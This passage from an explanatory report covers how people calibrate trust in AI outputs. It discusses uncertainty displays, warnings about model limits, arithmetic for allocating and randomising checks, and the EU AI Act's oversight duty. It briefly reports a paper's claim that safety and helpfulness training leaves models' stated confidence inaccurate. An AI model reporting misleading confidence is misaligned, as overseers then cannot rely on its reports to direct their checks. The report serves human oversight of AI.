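Bo and colleagues also highlighted improbable words, but their participants followed the advice less often, possibly because participants in the medical experiment could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded and so could clear most of the red from the screen. The medical participants also hadn't committed to answers of their own. In both experiments, the shading showed how predictable each word was, but a false statement can consist of very predictable words.

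Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncertainty estimates like those current methods produce, including cases where the model was wrong but confident. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how people would use accurate estimates.

The step-by-step display changed how people checked. Those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty figures, and clicked on fewer links. They searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, while people without a display showed no significant difference between the two. The display may have spared people some unnecessary searches, but it didn't help them reject wrong answers, since they agreed with about half of those.

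More accurate signals seem to help more. *What large language models know and what people think they know* reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. With the standard explanations, people overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The new wording brought their estimates closer to the truth (calibration) and made them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (resolution). However, these were estimates of accuracy, and people may not always act on them.

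Mark Steyvers, the lead author according to UC Irvine (2025), also worked on the experiment in which people learned to correct an AI's misleading confidence about coloured dots. The new wording made some of that correction for people in advance, which is useful when they rarely find out whether an answer was right.

How a system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal version of the warning had a weaker effect. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes other research in which people who saw hedged language accepted fewer answers but were no more accurate.

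Several other studies show that uncertainty displays change people's confidence, reliance or trust, but not whether the change is good. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw the uncertainty in a forecast were less confident in their decisions. Adding the forecast's past record made no significant difference. Their confidence was also not significantly related to how well they did the task, so losing some of it may have been harmless. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found in *More Than Confidence Scores* that people relied less on an AI's predictions when they saw how uncertain the predictions were, especially if the uncertainty came from randomness in the data rather than gaps in the AI's knowledge. In contrast, pharmacists in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* ended up trusting a pill-recognition system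 more if it came with a plot of its uncertainty.

Explanations can help if they give people something to check. In the quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. For example, a player who knows that a cited clue refers to a different composer can reject the AI's answer, even if the AI reports high confidence.

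### Telling people about a model's limits

Another approach is to tell people about an AI's weaknesses before they start. To test this, Ventura and colleagues gave their 418 participants different introductions to the skin-lesion system. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

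The researchers compared participants' trust in each prediction with six measures of the system's performance. On three of these measures, people who learned about the system's limits differed significantly in calibration from those who saw no examples. When the researchers used participants' estimates of accuracy instead of their trust, the groups differed significantly on four measures. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

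The warning about photographs may not have caused the difference between groups. The group that received it differed from a group that saw fewer examples and less information, but not significantly from the group that saw the same two examples without the warning. The researchers also found no reliable effect on a scale of general trust in the system once they accounted for differences between people.

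Ventura and colleagues found that the set of fifteen cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did (about 31% versus 3% for trust). They conclude that experience with the system matters more than information about it. But much of this difference could arise even if people learned nothing from the cases. Suppose everyone trusts the AI at 70%, and it gets 70% of one set of cases right and 50% of another. People who see the first set will be perfectly calibrated, and those who see the second will be off by 20 points. In the study, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

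The warning was also of limited use for judging particular lesions, because knowing that blurring can change a prediction doesn't tell people whether the AI is wrong about a particular clear photograph. A more useful warning would describe a kind of case they can recognise and give the AI's success rate on it. The experiment measured trust, not whether people accepted each prediction, so it can't show whether any of the introductions would have led to better decisions.

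### Deciding which outputs to check

People can also catch an AI's errors by checking its work, but they rarely have time to check everything. Suppose an office uses an AI for 1,000 pieces of work, and its overseer has time to check 200 of them. For now, assume that a check always finds an error if there is one.

| Task | Outputs | Success rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 400 | 98% | 8 |
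| Summaries | 400 | 92% | 32 |
| Calculations | 200 | 70% | 60 |

If the overseer spreads her checks evenly, she looks at a fifth of each kind of work and finds 20 of the 100 errors. If she checks every calculation, she finds 60. But if she assumes computers are good at arithmetic and trusts the calculations as much as the formatting, she spends all 200 checks on summaries and finds 16 errors, fewer than if she had chosen at random.

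Her overall trust may be close to accurate. If she trusts the AI at 98% for formatting and calculations and 92% for summaries, she expects 44 errors in total and is wrong only about the calculations. Because of that one mistake, she does all her checking in the wrong place. If she had a record of the AI's success rate on each task, she would know to check the calculations.

The AI's record may not be enough to decide what to check when several people use the AI and already check some of its work. Suppose the AI gets 30% of calculations and 8% of summaries wrong. Its users distrust the calculations and check 90% of them, but never check a summary. If the office adds random checks without knowing which outputs people have already checked, it would find a remaining error in 3% of the calculations it checks (30% × 10%) and 8% of the summaries, so it should check summaries, even though the AI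 is better at them.

An additional check on a task finds an error with probability (1 − r)(1 − k), where r is the AI's success rate and k is the share of outputs that people already check properly. The formula assumes that people are no more likely to check wrong outputs than right ones. The AI's measured record gives r. A forecast of people's trust can help estimate k, because people tend to check what they distrust. Models that predict how trust transfers from one robot task to another, or what people believe about a language model's next answer, could supply this forecast before anyone has used the AI for a new kind of work. If the office logs which outputs people check, it can measure k directly.

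Comparing trust with reliability also shows where people are wasting effort. If an AI formats correctly 98% of the time, but users trust its formatting at 70% and check most of it, they will find only one error in every 50 checks. Telling them the 98% figure could free them to check something else.

The damage an error does and the time a check takes also matter. If an error in a summary does ten times as much damage as an error in a calculation, checking a summary prevents more damage on average (8% × 10 = 0.8, compared with 0.3 for a calculation). And if a calculation takes twenty minutes to check but a summary takes two, the overseer can check ten summaries in the time one calculation takes. She should therefore compare how much damage she can expect each kind of check to prevent per minute.

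Real checks also miss errors. One participant in the medical experiment reported carefully verifying the answers through web searches and being very confident in them, but got only half right. If the overseer notices 90% of the errors in the summaries she checks but only 20% of those in calculations, she will find about 7 errors per 100 summaries and 6 per 100 calculations. Checking summaries would then be slightly better, unless someone better at arithmetic, or a calculator, can take over the calculations.

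An AI's uncertainty can direct checks more precisely than the type of task can. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that developers can use this uncertainty to send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer, without having to show it to users. Suppose the AI flags 100 of the 400 summaries, and these contain 24 of the 32 errors. Checking the flagged summaries would find an error 24% of the time, three times as often as checking summaries at random.

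This works only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. The paper argues that the later stages of training, which make models more helpful and safe, also tend to make their confidence less accurate. It adds that OpenAI published detailed calibration curves for GPT-4, but no major model release since has included an explicit evaluation of calibration. An office may therefore have to test for itself whether the outputs its AI flags as uncertain contain more errors than the rest.

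### Why some checks should be random

If the overseer checked only calculations because she knew they were the weak point, she would stop learning about the other tasks. If an update then cut the AI's success rate on summaries from 92% to 60%, errors in them would rise from 32 to 160, but her record would still show 92%.

She can guard against this by moving 20 of her checks from calculations to randomly chosen summaries. If nothing has changed, she finds only about 4 fewer errors. If the AI's success rate on summaries has fallen to 60%, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least five errors among the 20. At the old success rate, that chance is only about 2%, so five errors would be a good reason to look further. She should also check some of the formatting, for the same reason.

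The summaries to check have to be chosen at random. If people check only the ones that look suspicious, they will probably find errors more often than in summaries overall, and their record will make the AI look less reliable than it is. If they check only short summaries to save time, the record may make it look more reliable than it is. Random checks can also reveal that the office has grouped its tasks badly. The AI may be right about nearly all summaries of letters but only half of those that contain tables of figures, and an overseer who has always treated summaries as a single task won't know to look for the difference. Checks that depend on the AI's own uncertainty miss the errors it makes confidently.

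The right number of random checks depends on how fast the AI changes. An office could do more of them after an update and fewer once the results are stable.

### Building machines that fail where people expect

All these remedies try to fit people's expectations or checks to the machine. Developers could instead try to make the machine fail where people already expect it to, as Vafa and colleagues' proposal for judging language models implies. Presenting the same AI as a "black box" instead of a human-like assistant changes what people expect but not where the AI makes errors.

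Suppose the office could replace its AI with one that makes 120 errors instead of 100. The new AI gets half of the 200 longest summaries wrong, which accounts for 100 errors, and makes the other 20 in the remaining 800 pieces of work. The overseer expects long summaries to be the hardest task, so she checks them all and finds the 100 errors. That leaves 20 undetected, compared with 84 when she checked the original AI's summaries, so she gets better results with the new AI even though it makes more errors.

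The advantage shrinks if she has a good record of the original AI's performance. She would then check every calculation and leave 40 errors. She would also correct only 60 errors instead of 100, which could take much less time. If nobody checks anything, the original AI is better because it leaves 100 errors instead of 120.

A developer could also make the AI decline tasks that it often gets wrong. If it declined all 200 calculations, the office would avoid the 60 hidden errors and see which calculations were missing, but someone would have to do all of them by hand, including the 140 that the AI would have got right. If the AI's uncertainty is accurate, declining only the calculations it is unsure about would avoid errors while leaving fewer to do by hand.

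It is also unclear whose expectations developers should build for. An accountant and a nurse may disagree about which tasks are hard, and people's expectations change as they use AI more. Developers who give up some of an AI's ability so that it fits newcomers' expectations may gain only a temporary benefit, because the AI may surprise those same users once they have more experience.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that failures may only need to follow a rule people can learn, even if it surprises them at first. If an AI failed at every calculation with more than six digits and no others, the overseer could learn this in a day and check only the long ones. Limits on where driverless cars may operate work similarly, because a passenger can rely on the boundary without understanding the car. Developers might lose less capability by making failures regular than by making them match everyone's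 intuitions, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much they would lose either way.

### The duty to oversee AI in the European Union

Some organisations will be legally required to arrange human checking. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

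This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

There is little evidence that just knowing about automation bias makes people better overseers. The closest test described here is Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify, which may have helped with the law-school questions but not with the jar task. That reminder was about the AI's limits, not people's tendency to over-rely on it. A direct test would warn some overseers about automation bias, tell others nothing, and compare how many right and wrong outputs each group accepted.

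Many people already know that AI makes mistakes. In the medical experiment, participants in every group said they had checked answers for this reason, but the group that saw no uncertainty figures still agreed with about half of the AI's wrong answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how users respond to false statements by language models, says users must be aware of such errors to calibrate their trust, but notes that people who know little about a subject may not detect them. It also describes some people who responded to errors by giving up on the models instead of adjusting their trust.

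The office's overseer could understand automation bias and still make her original mistake. If the warning led her to check 300 summaries instead of 200, she would find 24 errors instead of 16, but she would still miss all 60 errors in the calculations. To find those, she needs to know which tasks the AI is bad at, which is closer to the Act's requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations. An employer could give her the AI's success rate for each task, updated through random checks. It could also occasionally insert known errors into the work and count how many she catches. This would test whether the oversight is effective without relying on how aware she feels.
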